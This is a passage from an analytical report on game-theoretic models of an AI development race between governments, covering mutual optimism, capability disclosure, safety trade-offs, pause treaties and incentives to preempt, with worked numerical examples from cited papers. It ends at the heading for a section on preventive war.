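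The objection about definitions is more serious. In the earlier example, A risked making the low offer to a strong B even though their minimum demands added up to only 0.99. Slantchev and Tarar would count both sides as optimistic, but under Fey and Ramsay's 2011 definition for bargaining there is no mutual optimism. The disagreement is only about whether to call the case mutual optimism, since everyone agrees about what happens in it.

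Fey and Ramsay are right that mutual optimism can't be the whole explanation, because talks can also fail when only one side is confident. Suppose each side is equally likely to be strong or weak, a strong state beats a weak one 80 percent of the time, and competing lowers each side's payoff by 0.05. If A is weak and asks for a share of just under 0.55, hoping that B is weak too, its expected payoff is about 0.35. If it asks for little enough to satisfy a strong B that knows A is weak, it gets only 0.25. A therefore risks a contest even though it thinks its chances of winning are low.

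Slantchev and Tarar are right that private information about strength can make rational rivals miss a deal both would have preferred, and this is the point that matters more for restraint. In their model, the rivals always reach that deal if they know the same facts. Nothing in Fey and Ramsay's work contradicts this, and they accept that private information can cause war in ways other than mutual optimism.

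### Looking for mutual optimism in past wars

Historical examples are harder to interpret if one confident state is enough to start a war. Confident predictions from leaders on both sides of a war are weak evidence that optimism caused it, because leaders who later settled may have made equally confident predictions. Leaders who expected to win may also have fought for a different reason. Fey and Ramsay doubt that Germany went to war in 1914 because it was optimistic. They quote Moltke, its chief of staff, as writing that the prospect of a later conflict with Russia left "no alternative but to fight a preventative war". This is a commitment problem, because he was worried about how the balance of power would change.

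A better test would compare disputes in which states had secrets about their strength with similar disputes in which they had none. Secret alliances would be useful for this, because a state with a secret ally knows something important that its rival doesn't. If such states fought more often than others, private information would be a likely reason.

Even a clear result would apply only partly to AI. A secret ally is much like a secret training method, since one side knows about it and could reveal it. It is much less like a belief that AI will soon automate its own research, or that engineers will be able to control AI, because neither side knows whether those beliefs are true.

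### Either side can keep racing

The 2007 theorem's central condition is that either side can bring an agreed settlement into force for both. AI rivalry doesn't meet it, because a pause in development needs the agreement of both governments, while either can race alone. A government can always stop its own programme, but that is surrender, since it hands its rival the lead and doesn't get half the prize.

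Suppose instead that Alice and Bob have to play unless both decline. If they think only about their own dice, each will decline with a 3 or lower. But Alice's choice matters only if Bob declines, which means he has a 3 or lower. If she has a 3, she can't lose to him and will probably win, so she should play. The same is true for Bob, so each now declines only with a 1 or a 2. That means Alice can only tie or win with a 2, so she should play then too. They end up declining only with a 1, and since both must decline to avoid playing, they play 35 times out of 36.

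Careful reasoning stopped every bet under the original rule, but it makes a bet almost certain under this one. Rational governments might likewise decide against a pause, because each would see the other's willingness to stop as a sign of weakness.

Suppose A thinks B has either a 0.6 or a 0.3 chance of winning, with equal probability, and racing costs each side 0.05 of the prize. There is no danger of catastrophe. A treaty would give each side half the prize. A rates its own chance at 0.55, so racing is worth 0.50 to it, the same as the treaty. But B would sign only if its chance were 0.3. If B agrees, A learns that its own chance is 0.7 and that racing is worth 0.65, so it no longer wants the treaty. An American official who hears that China is eager for a pause might reason this way, and so might a Chinese official who hears the same about the United States.

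This changes if playing costs Alice and Bob more than 5/6 each. Both can then decline whatever they roll, because even a 6 is no longer worth playing against someone who would otherwise decline. In an AI race, the danger of a catastrophe could have the same effect. A government would then have less reason to treat its rival's wish for a pause as a sign of weakness, since a strong rival would want one too.

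### What a refusal to pause reveals

If B refuses the treaty in the last example, A should become less optimistic, which can make the next negotiation easier. Only a strong B would refuse, so A's estimate of its own chance falls from 0.55 to 0.4, and its minimum demand falls from 0.50 to 0.35. A strong B demands 0.55, so the two demands added up to 1.05 before the refusal, which ruled out a deal. They now add up to 0.90, so a treaty that gave B a larger share would suit both.

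But a weak B may also bluff, as Slantchev and Tarar point out, by refusing in the hope of a better offer. If a weak B refuses more than half the time, A learns too little from a refusal, and the demands still add up to more than 1.

B might also refuse because it isn't afraid of AI. If B sees no danger of catastrophe, it will refuse an even split when it puts its chance of winning above 0.55. If it puts the danger at 20 percent and D is zero, it will refuse only when it puts its chance above about 0.69. A government that wrongly assumes its rival shares its fear will therefore overestimate the rival's strength after a refusal. It may then race harder, even though the rival refused out of complacency.

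B may refuse a treaty because it has little fear of advanced AI, or because it believes the danger is real but doesn't trust A to keep the treaty. If the reason is low fear, A has to decide whether to become less afraid itself. A should lower its own estimate of the danger if B has done secret research that shows how to control advanced AI, but not if B simply hasn't looked into the danger.

Better intelligence can do harm if only one side has it. Fey and Ramsay (2019), in *Reasoning about War with Uncertainty about Victory*, show that when both sides are optimistic, giving one of them full information can lead to war even where they would otherwise have settled. For example, the two states that both have a defence against the new weapon keep the peace because each infers from the other's restraint that the other doesn't have the weapon. But if one state learns exactly what the other has,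 it will hold back even if it has the weapon, because it knows the weapon would probably fail. If the uninformed state knows that its rival has this information, it can no longer infer anything from its rival's restraint, so it goes back to its original estimate of 0.57 and attacks.

### Confidence that doesn't come from secrets

So far, each side's confidence has come from private information. Slantchev and Tarar list other possible sources, including psychological bias, nationalist fervour and evolved habits of mind. The false hopes Blainey described came mostly from sources like these. A leader who is sure of his own superiority, and thinks his rival is too foolish to see it, will learn nothing from her willingness to fight. If she feels the same about him, they can find out who is stronger only through the contest itself.

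Fey and Ramsay prove that the 2007 theorem still holds under some kinds of bias. Leaders can ignore bad news or fail to notice what a lack of news implies, provided that they never rule out the truth and that their errors follow a certain pattern. For instance, two rulers who recognise when victory is close but never realise when defeat is certain would still not both choose a wasteful war if either could have a settlement instead.

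The theorem does fail under a more selective form of wishful thinking. In one of Fey and Ramsay's examples, a state could lose in two ways and win in one. Whenever it is about to lose, it still considers a win possible but dismisses the other way of losing. It puts its chance of winning at 60 percent when a fair estimate would be 43 percent. Its rival, which makes no such mistake, puts its own chance at 57 percent. Both may then choose to fight, but only if war costs each of them less than about 1.4 percent of the prize. A bias of this size would not lead to an expensive war, but it could sustain a low-cost race.

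Two governments might also disagree because they started from different beliefs. One might always have expected AI to improve suddenly, while the other expected slow progress. Fey and Ramsay show that different starting beliefs are mathematically equivalent to certain errors in handling information, and that they can also make war possible under their original rules. The two governments could then share every secret and still hold estimates of 0.7 and 0.6. Each would already know why the other refused to pause, but would think the other government was mistaken.

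This seems likely to be a large part of the problem in AI, because governments have no past race to superintelligence that could correct their first impressions, and inspections can't show what a six-month lead would be worth in five years.

Even so, two governments that openly disagree might be able to settle by agreeing on a measurement. Suppose a treaty gave the whole prize to whichever side did better in joint tests of their AI systems, and both believed the tests would favour the side that would have won the race. A would expect 0.7 from the tests and B would expect 0.6. Racing is worth only 0.65 to A and 0.55 to B, so both would accept the treaty while still disagreeing about who would win. In practice they would more likely let the tests decide who got the larger share of computing power. They would still have to agree on the tests beforehand, and the loser would have to accept the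 result.

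## What happens to a race when capabilities are revealed

Joint tests would show two governments how their AI systems compare. If the governments then failed to agree on a treaty, they would go on racing, but with a better idea of each other's strength. That knowledge should reduce mutual optimism, but Emery-Xu and colleagues found that it can make the race safer or more dangerous, depending on how close the rivals are and how much a small lead matters.

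In the earlier examples the catastrophe estimate, r, was a fixed number. In their model the states determine the danger themselves.

### How the model works

Each of two states has a capability x, which depends on things it can't change quickly, such as its wealth. Every value between 0 and a maximum μ is equally likely. Each state then chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a state down, so its performance in the race is x − s. A state with a capability of 1.0 that takes full precautions performs the same as a state with a capability of 0.2 that sets its safety at 0.2.

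If the two performances are kA and kB, A wins with probability

e^(m·kA) / [e^(m·kA) + e^(m·kB)].

This is a logistic function, and m is the decisiveness of the race. If m is 0, the race is a coin toss whatever the states do. If m is 6, a performance lead of 0.1 gives a 65 percent chance of winning, and if m is 20 it gives 88 percent. As m grows without limit, the better performer's chance of winning approaches 100 percent.

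The winner then uses the technology, which succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster for both states with probability 1 − s. A state gets 1 if it wins and succeeds, 1 − η if its rival wins and succeeds, and 0 if there is a disaster, where η is the enmity between the states. When enmity is at its maximum of 1, a state minds its rival's success as much as a disaster.

Cutting safety therefore makes a state more likely to win but makes winning worth less. How much safety it will cut depends on what it knows, and Emery-Xu and colleagues compare three cases.

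When neither state knows even its own capability, neither can tell whether cutting corners would help, so both are cautious. This case is never more dangerous than the one in which each state knows only its own capability, but it is the least realistic, since governments know something about their own programmes.

If capabilities are private, each state knows only its own. A weak state takes bigger risks because it expects to face a stronger rival, and most of the danger comes from races that a weak state wins.

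If capabilities are public, how much safety rivals give up depends on the gap between them. A leader that learns it is far ahead can take precautions and still expect to win, but rivals that learn they are close will both give up a little safety because doing so could decide the race.

In the paper's main illustration, where μ is 1.44 and η is 0.9, public capabilities are less risky than private ones when m is below 6 and riskier when m is above 6. This added risk shrinks again when decisiveness is extreme. If the better performer always wins, the danger calculated from the formulas is about 49 percent whether capabilities are private or public, compared with 20 percent when capabilities are unknown.

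### A close pair and a distant pair

These averages combine pairs of rivals that differ widely. Suppose the leader has a capability x of 1.0, the better performer always wins, and η is 0.9. If capabilities are private, the leader sets its safety at x/(1 + η), or 0.53, whatever its rival's strength, so the chance of disaster is 47 percent.

If capabilities are public, the leader's safety is the gap between its capability and the rival's, divided by η, up to a maximum of 1. Against a rival with a capability of 0.9, the gap is 0.1, so the leader's safety falls to 0.11 and the chance of disaster rises to 89 percent. Against a rival with a capability of 0.2, the gap is 0.8, so the leader's safety rises to 0.89 and the chance of disaster falls to 11 percent.

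Solving the public case for less decisive races gives the other rows of this table.

| Decisiveness (m) | Chance of disaster, capabilities 1.0 and 0.9 | Chance of disaster, capabilities 1.0 and 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 26% | 12% |
| 6 | 62% | 25% |
| No limit | 89% | 11% |

The close pair becomes much safer as luck matters more, because giving up safety gives less of an advantage. The distant pair is most dangerous in the middle row, where the leader sets its safety at 0.86 and the laggard at 0.29, and the laggard wins one race in five.

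Ending mutual optimism does not in itself make a race safer, as the close pair shows. If capabilities are private and the better performer always wins, the state with capability 1.0 puts its chance of winning at 69 percent, and the state with 0.9 puts its own at about 63 percent. Publishing their capabilities corrects this mutual optimism but nearly doubles the danger.

Revealing capabilities does make a deal more attractive to the close pair. While capabilities are private, the two states expect 0.39 and 0.32 from racing, about 0.70 in total. Once capabilities are public, they expect 0.11 and 0.01. If they agreed that one of them would develop the technology with full precautions, they would have 1.1 between them, so revealing their capabilities raises the gain from a deal from about 0.40 to 0.98. For the distant pair, it cuts the gain from about 0.66 to 0.12, because the race has become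 fairly safe. Openness therefore matters most between close rivals, who benefit from it if they can make a deal but face more danger if they can't.

### Why an earlier model was more pessimistic

The model generalises an earlier one in which information did more harm. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) used the same trade-off between capability and safety but assumed that the team with the highest score always wins. They found that the race is safest when no team knows any team's capability, its own included, and that at maximum enmity it is safer for teams to know only their own capability than to know everyone's. They called this "the curse of too much information".

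They explained this by comparing how often each case goes wrong. When capabilities are private, a dangerous winner has to be weak, and a weak team wins only if its rivals are weak too. When capabilities are public, the top two teams only have to be close, even if both are strong. With two teams and a wide range of capabilities, the teams are less likely to both be weak than to be close. If μ is 3 and η is 0.9, their formulas give a 13 percent chance of disaster with private capabilities and 27 percent with public ones.

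The two models differ mostly because one assumes that the slightest advantage guarantees victory. Under that assumption, close rivals who can see each other's capabilities keep cutting safety to get ahead. Emery-Xu and colleagues let luck decide some races, which weakens this incentive. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, similarly trace the harm to teams knowing exactly what they must do to outdo each other, and to the assumption that doing slightly more brings all the benefits. Since nobody yet knows what it would take to build transformative AI, they expect information to be more helpful in the near term.

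Armstrong and colleagues noted that public capabilities can be safer when enmity and the range of capabilities are both low. This exception may matter for AI, because a government that thinks a catastrophe is much worse than losing has low enmity in the model's sense. Enmity, η, equals 1/(1 + D), where D is the catastrophe cost, so an enmity of 0.9 means that a catastrophe is barely worse than losing. The next table applies Armstrong and colleagues' formulas to two rivals, with μ at 1.44.

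| Catastrophe cost (D) | Enmity (η) | Unknown | Private | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.11 | 0.90 | 20% | 49% | 49% |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0% | 36% | 31% |
| 5 | 0.17 | 0% | 22% | 11% |

Two governments that fear a catastrophe could therefore be safer with public capabilities even if the better performer always wins. This doesn't hold for every range of capabilities. If μ is 3, private capabilities are safer in all three rows, sometimes slightly and sometimes clearly, though the danger is lower throughout.

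### Does the history fit?

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their argument with Cold War races. In 1957 Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union might have hundreds of long-range missiles by 1959. The United States hurried to catch up. By 1961 it had learned that the Soviet Union had only four such missiles, compared with its own 40. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that proof of the Soviet Union's actual strength might have prevented the race, since a state that knows it is far behind has less reason to compete.

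The case shows that a false belief about a rival can speed up a race, but it is weak evidence that learning the truth slows one down. The United States had more than 1,000 of these missiles by 1965, so most of the build-up came after it discovered its mistake. The Americans had also been too pessimistic, since they thought they were behind when they were ahead.

The paper's example of a public race between close rivals is the one that followed the Soviet Union's launch of the Sputnik satellite in October 1957. President Eisenhower had given the American satellite programme low priority but sped it up after Sputnik, and the first American satellite followed in January 1958. By contrast, South Africa built nuclear weapons in secret without prompting its rivals to do the same. These examples fit the model's predictions about effort better than its predictions about shared disasters, since a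 rushed satellite launch endangers few people abroad.

The history of the atomic bomb suggests that decisiveness can rise during a race. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists in several countries still published important results. By 1942 the Americans could forecast their progress much more accurately, and were spending heavily and keeping their work secret. If AI follows the same path, openness would help most early on and could become dangerous near the end. But Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge that decisiveness is hard to measure, and they assume that both states know it. A government that wrongly thought a tiny lead would decide the race might cut safety needlessly.

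They also consider races in which both sides run dangerous tests, so the loser's precautions matter too. This fits AI better, since companies test and release systems throughout. Each state then gets less of the benefit of its own caution and takes less care. When capabilities are unknown and the winner is certain, counting both states' precautions equally raises the danger from 20 to 56 percent.

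How a laggard behaves would then matter even if it had little chance of winning. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants' position in a simplified AI race and their earlier interactions influenced how often they chose unsafe development. They chose it less when the maximum risk to themselves was high. Telling a government that it is behind could therefore make it more reckless, although a game played by volunteers is only indirect evidence about governments.

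### When rivals can respond to what they see

In these models, the states learn each other's capabilities once and then choose their levels of safety. Real rivals can keep watching each other, and what they learn can help them enforce restraint.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study two firms that can change speed at any time, and suggest that their results might also apply to the United States and China. Safety research advances at a steady rate g, slower than the firms' top speed of 1. A disaster could end both firms' profits, but only if at least one firm's AI gets ahead of safety research. The firms can keep to the safe pace if each threatens to race forever once it sees the other speeding up.

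If a firm can hide its internal systems for a time L, it can gain a lead of L(1 − g) before its rival responds. When the danger is moderate, the threat of that response deters racing only up to a maximum delay, which is longer when the danger is greater. With the growth, discount and safety rates from one of the paper's examples, raising a constant hazard from 0.6 to 0.9 makes the maximum delay about seven times as long. If the danger is low enough, even immediate disclosure can't keep the firms to the safe pace. Fudenberg and Koh see the limit on delay as a reason to let outside evaluators work inside AI companies and report on unreleased systems. But disclosure only makes restraint possible, because both firms may still race if each expects the other to, however quickly they can observe each other.

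Partial transparency can also do harm. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* (2026), each firm can stop for good, and its rival finds out after a random delay. If the delay is usually long, both may race until a disaster occurs, because a firm that stopped would fall far behind before its rival noticed. If each firm also suspects that the other might never stop, shortening the delay reduces the disadvantage of stopping first, but it also reduces the disadvantage of waiting for proof that the rival has stopped. When trust is moderate, a small improvement in transparency can therefore destroy an arrangement in which both stop at once, and a larger one can restore it.

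Rivals could go further and publish the discoveries themselves. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three laboratories that publish their capability findings immediately. None can get ahead, and each bears the whole danger that its research adds, so they slow to the pace they would have chosen together. In the paper's main scenario, racing laboratories take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Coordinated laboratories would take 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 percent to about 4 percent.

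These figures come from an illustrative scenario and are not estimates of the real danger. Gan notes that real laboratories publish late, keep some research private and have foreign rivals who can read what they publish. A government that expects to win would also lose the most by giving away its discoveries, so mutual optimism could prevent the arrangement that would make that optimism irrelevant.

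### Three kinds of information

Almost all these results are about learning who is ahead. Governments could also learn how dangerous the technology is or how to make it safer, and there is no reason to expect that knowledge to have the same effects.

The models are of little use for studying what happens when rivals learn how dangerous AI is. Emery-Xu and colleagues assume that both states know the chance of disaster at every level of safety, and Fudenberg and Koh assume that firms know how the danger grows. Their models allow comparisons between more and less dangerous technologies, but no state or firm in them discovers that it has misjudged the danger. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that states take at least as much care on average when disasters are more harmful, but this result concerns what states value rather than what they learn.

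*Safety Not Guaranteed*, a paper by Stafford, Trager and Allan Dafoe, finds that when competitors are holding back the riskiest technologies, risk compensation can weaken or reverse the benefit of making those technologies safer. For example, a state might refuse to use a system with a 20 percent chance of causing a disaster, but use it once researchers have cut the chance to 10 percent. The research would then have raised the danger from zero to 10 percent. Safety methods can still help a great deal if states were going to use the technology anyway.

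### Sharing knowledge in return for abstention

In a preliminary draft titled after the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), Stafford and Trager consider a pact in which the leader shares some of its knowledge with the laggard and the laggard stops its own research. The IAEA helps countries use nuclear energy while checking that they aren't building weapons.

In the model, each state decides in every period whether to pay for research. Research may produce a useful discovery, and it may cause an accident that harms both states. Any discovery might be transformative AI, which ends the race and gives the winner a lasting advantage. Under the pact, the leader hands over one older discovery each time it makes a new one, so the gap stays the same. If either state breaks the pact, both go back to racing.

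The leader gains because it is sure to reach transformative AI first. The laggard gets a steady supply of tested technology without paying for research, and both suffer fewer accidents because only one of them is experimenting.

Whether the pact holds depends on how much ordinary discoveries are worth and how far the laggard is behind. If ordinary discoveries are worth little, the laggard has to be far enough behind that it sees little point in competing. If they are worth more, the laggard will do research however far behind it is, and the gap may have to be neither too small nor too large. In one example, the pact works only if the leader is exactly two discoveries ahead. With a gap of one, the laggard would rather try to overtake. With a gap of three or more, the leader isn't worried enough to share. If ordinary discoveries are too valuable, the pact fails whatever the gap.

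Surprisingly, high stakes can help rivals reach a pact. When Stafford and Trager cut the harm from losing the race to a quarter of its value in that example, the leader would no longer offer the pact at any gap, even though the laggard would always accept it.

The two states also have to agree on the size of the gap. Suppose the leader is two discoveries ahead. If it thinks it is three ahead, it won't share, and if the laggard thinks it is only one behind, it won't stop. The deal fails if either side overestimates its position by even one discovery. Revealing capabilities could therefore save a pact, even though without a pact it could make a close race more dangerous.

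If the leader paid the laggard to stop, the gap between them would grow, and the leader would eventually have no reason to keep paying. The laggard can foresee this and may refuse from the start. Sharing knowledge instead keeps the laggard strong enough to race again if the leader cheats. In some cases, though, only payments work.

The pact can sometimes survive poor monitoring. A laggard that can do research in secret may still prefer not to when transformative AI is far off or accidents are likely to be severe. If the laggard can't see the leader's discoveries, the leader can share something on a fixed schedule, though a run of bad luck might leave it with nothing to share and end the pact. Stafford and Trager test these problems separately, so they don't show that a pact would survive if both sides could hide their work.

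Stafford and Trager's historical example is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, in which states without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them in return for guaranteed access to civilian nuclear technology. About 40 countries could build nuclear weapons, but only nine have them. Stafford and Trager concede that alliances also helped limit the spread, and that some studies link civilian nuclear assistance to a greater risk of weapons programmes. The leading states also already had the bomb when they negotiated the treaty, whereas an AI pact would have to persuade the laggard to stop while it could still hope to finish first.

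## Why agreeing on the danger may not be enough

Suppose two governments have resolved every disagreement described so far. They know they are evenly matched, and they agree, correctly, on how likely a race is to end in catastrophe and how bad that would be. Both would do better if neither raced than if both did. But each decides separately, and it may do even better by racing while the other holds back.

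### An example with two thresholds

The numbers in this example are this report's own. Each of two equal rivals either races or pauses. If both pause, each gets half the prize, or 0.5. Racing lowers a state's payoff by 0.05. A state that races alone wins unless there is a catastrophe, which has a probability of 0.15. If both race, each is equally likely to win, but the probability of catastrophe rises to 0.2 because each cuts corners to keep up with the other. The table gives a state's expected payoff, where D is the harm from a catastrophe.

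| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| State pauses | 0.50 | −0.15D |
| State races | 0.80 − 0.15D | 0.35 − 0.20D |

If D is 1 and the rival pauses, a state gets 0.65 by racing and 0.50 by pausing too. If the rival races, the state gets 0.15 by racing and −0.15 by pausing. Racing is best whatever the rival does, so both race and get 0.15 each, when they could have had 0.50 each by both pausing. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it arises here whenever D is below 2.

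If D is 4, racing alone is worth only 0.20, so neither state wants to break a pause. But if its rival races, a state loses 0.45 by racing and 0.60 by pausing, so it races too. Mutual pausing and mutual racing are both stable for any D between 2 and 7. Each state's choice therefore depends on what it expects its rival to do. With D at 4, it should pause if it thinks the rival is more than 33 percent likely to pause. With D at 3, that threshold rises to 57 percent.

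If D is above 7, pausing is best whatever the rival does. Joining the race would give a state an even chance of winning but raise the chance of catastrophe from 0.15 to 0.2, and when D is this high, the extra danger outweighs the prize.

An enforceable treaty would suit both states at any D, because their payoffs from a mutual race add up to at most 0.70. If they agree about the facts, they therefore have a bargaining range. Without enforcement, a pause lasts only if neither side wants to break it, which in this example requires D to be at least 2.

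### When the danger drops out of the decision

The upper threshold exists only because two racing states are more dangerous than one. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 0.15 whether one state races or both do. A state with a racing rival then gets 0.375 − 0.15D by racing and −0.15D by pausing. Racing is better by 0.375 however large D is, so no value of D makes a state pause while its rival races. The lower threshold stays at 2.

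Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, derives the same result for the moment when somebody is about to deploy AGI. Let V be the value of the AGI, π the chance that it is safe, I the cost of deploying it, and S the share of its value that goes to the side that doesn't deploy first. The two sides can expect

Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I.

Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D.

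A catastrophe hurts both states equally, so the term containing D cancels when a state compares leading with following. It prefers to lead whenever (1 − 2S)πV is greater than I. For example, if V is 1, π is 0.8, I is 0.05, S is 0 and D is 5, leading is worth −0.25 and following is worth −1. Each state would therefore rather deploy first, although both would be better off if nobody deployed.

Tan calls the conditions in which this happens the "suicide region" and shows that it grows as D grows. A higher D doesn't change when states deploy, but it lowers the expected payoff of deploying. Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, in which a state that doesn't strike survives as long as its rival doesn't strike either, so the harm from nuclear war is a reason only against striking. In Tan's race, holding back offers no protection because the rival will deploy instead.

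The result depends on the assumption that the rival's AGI would be exactly as dangerous as the state's own. If each side thinks its own would be safer, D no longer cancels out and becomes a further reason to race, for the same reason that distrust of a rival's controls did earlier. But D can also be a reason to hold back, if doing so leads the rival to spend longer on safety research. In Tan's model, the chance that AGI is safe rises with the time spent on that research. At a learning rate of 0.2 a year, it is 63 percent after five years and 70 percent after six. If holding back led the rival to take the extra year, and V, I and S were as before, the state would prefer to hold back when D was above about 8.7.

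So the claim that danger can't slow a race would be wrong if one side's restraint made the other more careful. ChinaTalk, for example, argues that Chinese laboratories would slow down if American ones did. Events could test Tan's prediction that a limited disaster would not slow the race by itself, because it would mainly raise estimates of D. Such a disaster might also lower estimates of π, which doesn't cancel, but with the numbers above, π would have to fall below 0.05 before leading stopped being worthwhile.

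### Choosing before the race starts

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, reach a more hopeful result. In their model, two countries simultaneously choose between a normal pace and a faster, less careful one. The country that develops AGI first gets a payoff of A, and the other gets B. If either country chooses the faster pace, both lose c, which represents the harm from loss of control, misuse and conflict between great powers. A country that keeps to the normal pace while its rival speeds up still has a chance x, below one half, of finishing first.

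Mutual restraint is stable if the danger, c, is greater than (0.5 − x)(A − B), which is what a country gains by speeding up alone. That gain is always less than half of A − B, the full advantage of being first. If A is 1, B is zero and x is 0.2, then c has to exceed 0.3. If c is smaller than the gain, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. Mutual optimism does not cause this dilemma, because the countries have the same information and the same view of the risks.

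This model and Tan's give the same result when the rival is already racing, although they seem to contradict each other. Abraham and colleagues assume that c is the same whether one country speeds up or both do. A country with a racing rival will bear c in any case, so it does better by racing too, however large c is. Tan starts from that situation, whereas Abraham and colleagues also ask what a country would do if its rival held back. A large shared danger can therefore prevent a race from starting but can't stop one that is already under way.

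Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that the game would change if two countries racing were more dangerous than one. In the example above, this added danger creates the upper threshold. Root also finds that adding cumulative risks to a model of the race could create conditions for cooperation. A more basic assumption is that speed causes the danger. If careful development were just as likely as hurried development to end in catastrophe, a country would gain no safety by choosing it, and this model would no longer support mutual restraint.

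In a longer version of the model, the countries choose again in each round until AGI arrives, and collect the returns from ordinary AI progress until then. Suppose that speeding up alone would gain a country 0.1 when AGI arrived, even after counting the danger, but would earn it 0.02 less than the normal pace in every earlier round. If each country must choose one pace and keep to it, mutual restraint is stable only while the chance of AGI arriving in a given round is below one in six. As AGI gets closer, the interim returns matter less and the temptation to speed up grows. Tan similarly expects that, even with good monitoring, the race would be calm while both sides could see that neither was near AGI, but would end in a sprint once one of them was.

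### A trust dilemma

*The Manhattan Trap* describes the race to superintelligence as a trust dilemma, in which each state would rather pause with its rival than race alone. In the example, this means D is above 2. The paper assumes that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that rational states put survival first. It argues that these assumptions make a race extremely dangerous, even though supporters of racing might use them to justify it.

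*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, also disputes the common view of the race. Supporters of racing often say that if their country doesn't build AGI, a worse one will. That would be a good reason to race if a rival is racing, but countries in a trust dilemma also have reason to race when their rivals do. To show that the race is a prisoner's dilemma, supporters would have to show that their country should keep racing even if everyone else had stopped.

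This also suggests how *The Manhattan Trap* could be wrong. If a government kept racing despite good evidence that its rival had stopped, it either cared less about the danger than the paper assumes or thought the danger was small. Refusing to pause first is much weaker evidence of either, because a government in a trust dilemma would do the same.

### When one side is ahead

The example assumes equal rivals. Roussel and colleagues, whose model of a moratorium has similar payoffs, also consider what happens when one state leads. The next table applies their formulas to a winner-takes-all race, using the lower of their two levels of technological uncertainty. In the right-hand column, the leader would have an 88 percent chance of winning if both states made the same choice.

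| Catastrophe cost (D) | Equal rivals | One state well ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Both race | Both race |
| 3 | Both race or both pause | Leader pauses, laggard races |
| 5 | Both race or both pause | Both pause |
| 10 | Both pause | Both pause |

Roussel and colleagues call these cases Preemption when both race, Safe Harmony when both pause, Trust when either of those outcomes is stable, and Subversion when only the laggard races. In Subversion, the leader is far enough ahead to be careful, but the laggard can raise its chance of winning from 12 to 38 percent by cutting corners. A lead can also make a pause easier. With D at 5, the leader will pause whatever the laggard does, and the laggard then prefers to pause too, whereas equal rivals with the same D might race because they don't trust each other.

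The model's thresholds of about 1.6 and 8.9 for equal rivals also depend on how much speed helps and how much the loser suffers. If technological uncertainty is twice as high, they fall to about 0.8 and 2.2, because hurrying gives a smaller advantage. If the loser of a safe race keeps 30 percent of the prize, they are about 0.8 and 5.9.

The model's key assumption is that a state can pause and still win. If equal rivals both pause, each wins half the time and builds superintelligence safely, which sounds more like careful development than a moratorium. This assumption also produces the upper threshold. A state that pauses alone still wins 18 percent of the time, so pausing lowers the chance of catastrophe from 15 percent to about 12. If pausing meant stopping work and giving up any chance of winning, the danger would stay at 15 percent, D would cancel as it does in Tan's model, and no level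 of fear would make one state pause while the other raced. The model also assumes that the race ends when somebody wins, but as Roussel and colleagues point out, the loser might carry on and build a dangerous system of its own.

They argue that governments increasingly see loss of control as harmful, citing open letters from researchers, opinion polls and the creation of national AI safety institutes. Tan observes that the United States and China sped up in 2024 and 2025 while experts were warning of disaster, and takes this as support for the cancellation result. Neither observation helps much in deciding which model is right. Governments can set up safety institutes without thinking a catastrophe would be several times as bad as victory is good. The United States and China would also have sped up if they had thought the danger was small, or if each had feared a catastrophe but expected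 the other to race.

### Promises that the winner could break

If fear isn't enough to prevent a race, the two sides could try to change the payoffs. Tan proposes that whoever deploys AGI should first deposit a large sum, which it would lose if it deployed without an independent safety certificate. Only the side that deploys would risk this money, so the loss wouldn't cancel out. The penalty would have to be 2D to make that side take full account of the harm to both. Tan concedes that nobody could deposit twice the cost of global ruin, but thinks smaller deposits could discourage deployments that risk survivable disasters.

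Governments also have no regulator above them to collect the money. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Brundage suggests that a coalition of states could use tariffs, financial restrictions, trade embargoes and, in extreme cases, the threat of force to punish countries that break agreed safety standards. In the example with two thresholds, a penalty worth more than 0.3 of the prize would stop either state from breaking a mutual pause, even if D were zero. The penalty would have to take effect before the cheater won, since a dominant state might ignore it.

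Another approach is to make losing less painful. If the winner of a safe race had to give the loser a fifth of the prize, the two thresholds would fall from 2 and 7 to about 0.9 and 3.6. If the winner had to give up 42 percent, pausing would be best whatever the rival did, even if D were zero. Tan recommends sharing the prize for this reason, and suggests a treaty to redistribute the gains from AGI once someone has built it.

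An agreement to share the winnings runs into the commitment problem, because the winner could refuse to share. Greater fear of AI doesn't solve this. Fear gives a state a reason to keep to a pause, since breaking it would expose that state to the danger of a race. But a state that has already built a safe superintelligence has nothing left to fear from the race, so it would need some other reason to share.

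Fear may not sustain a pause forever either. Suppose safety research during the pause halves the chance of catastrophe, to 0.075 if one state races and 0.1 if both do. The lower threshold then rises from 2 to 5. Two states with D at 4 would have kept the pause before the research succeeded, but now each does better by breaking it. Both would therefore race, with a 10 percent chance of catastrophe and an expected payoff of zero, compared with 0.5 under the pause. A treaty that relied on fear would need another means of enforcement before the research made racing attractive again.

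A state might need fewer promises if it could protect its own interests after losing. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) advise the United States to focus on avoiding strategic disaster, whatever course AI development takes, instead of trying to win the race or slow it down. They recommend a more resilient AI ecosystem and better ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled forces. If such measures let the loser keep a fifth of the prize on its own, they would lower the thresholds as much as a promise of the same share would, without relying on the winner's goodwill.

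### Preventive war

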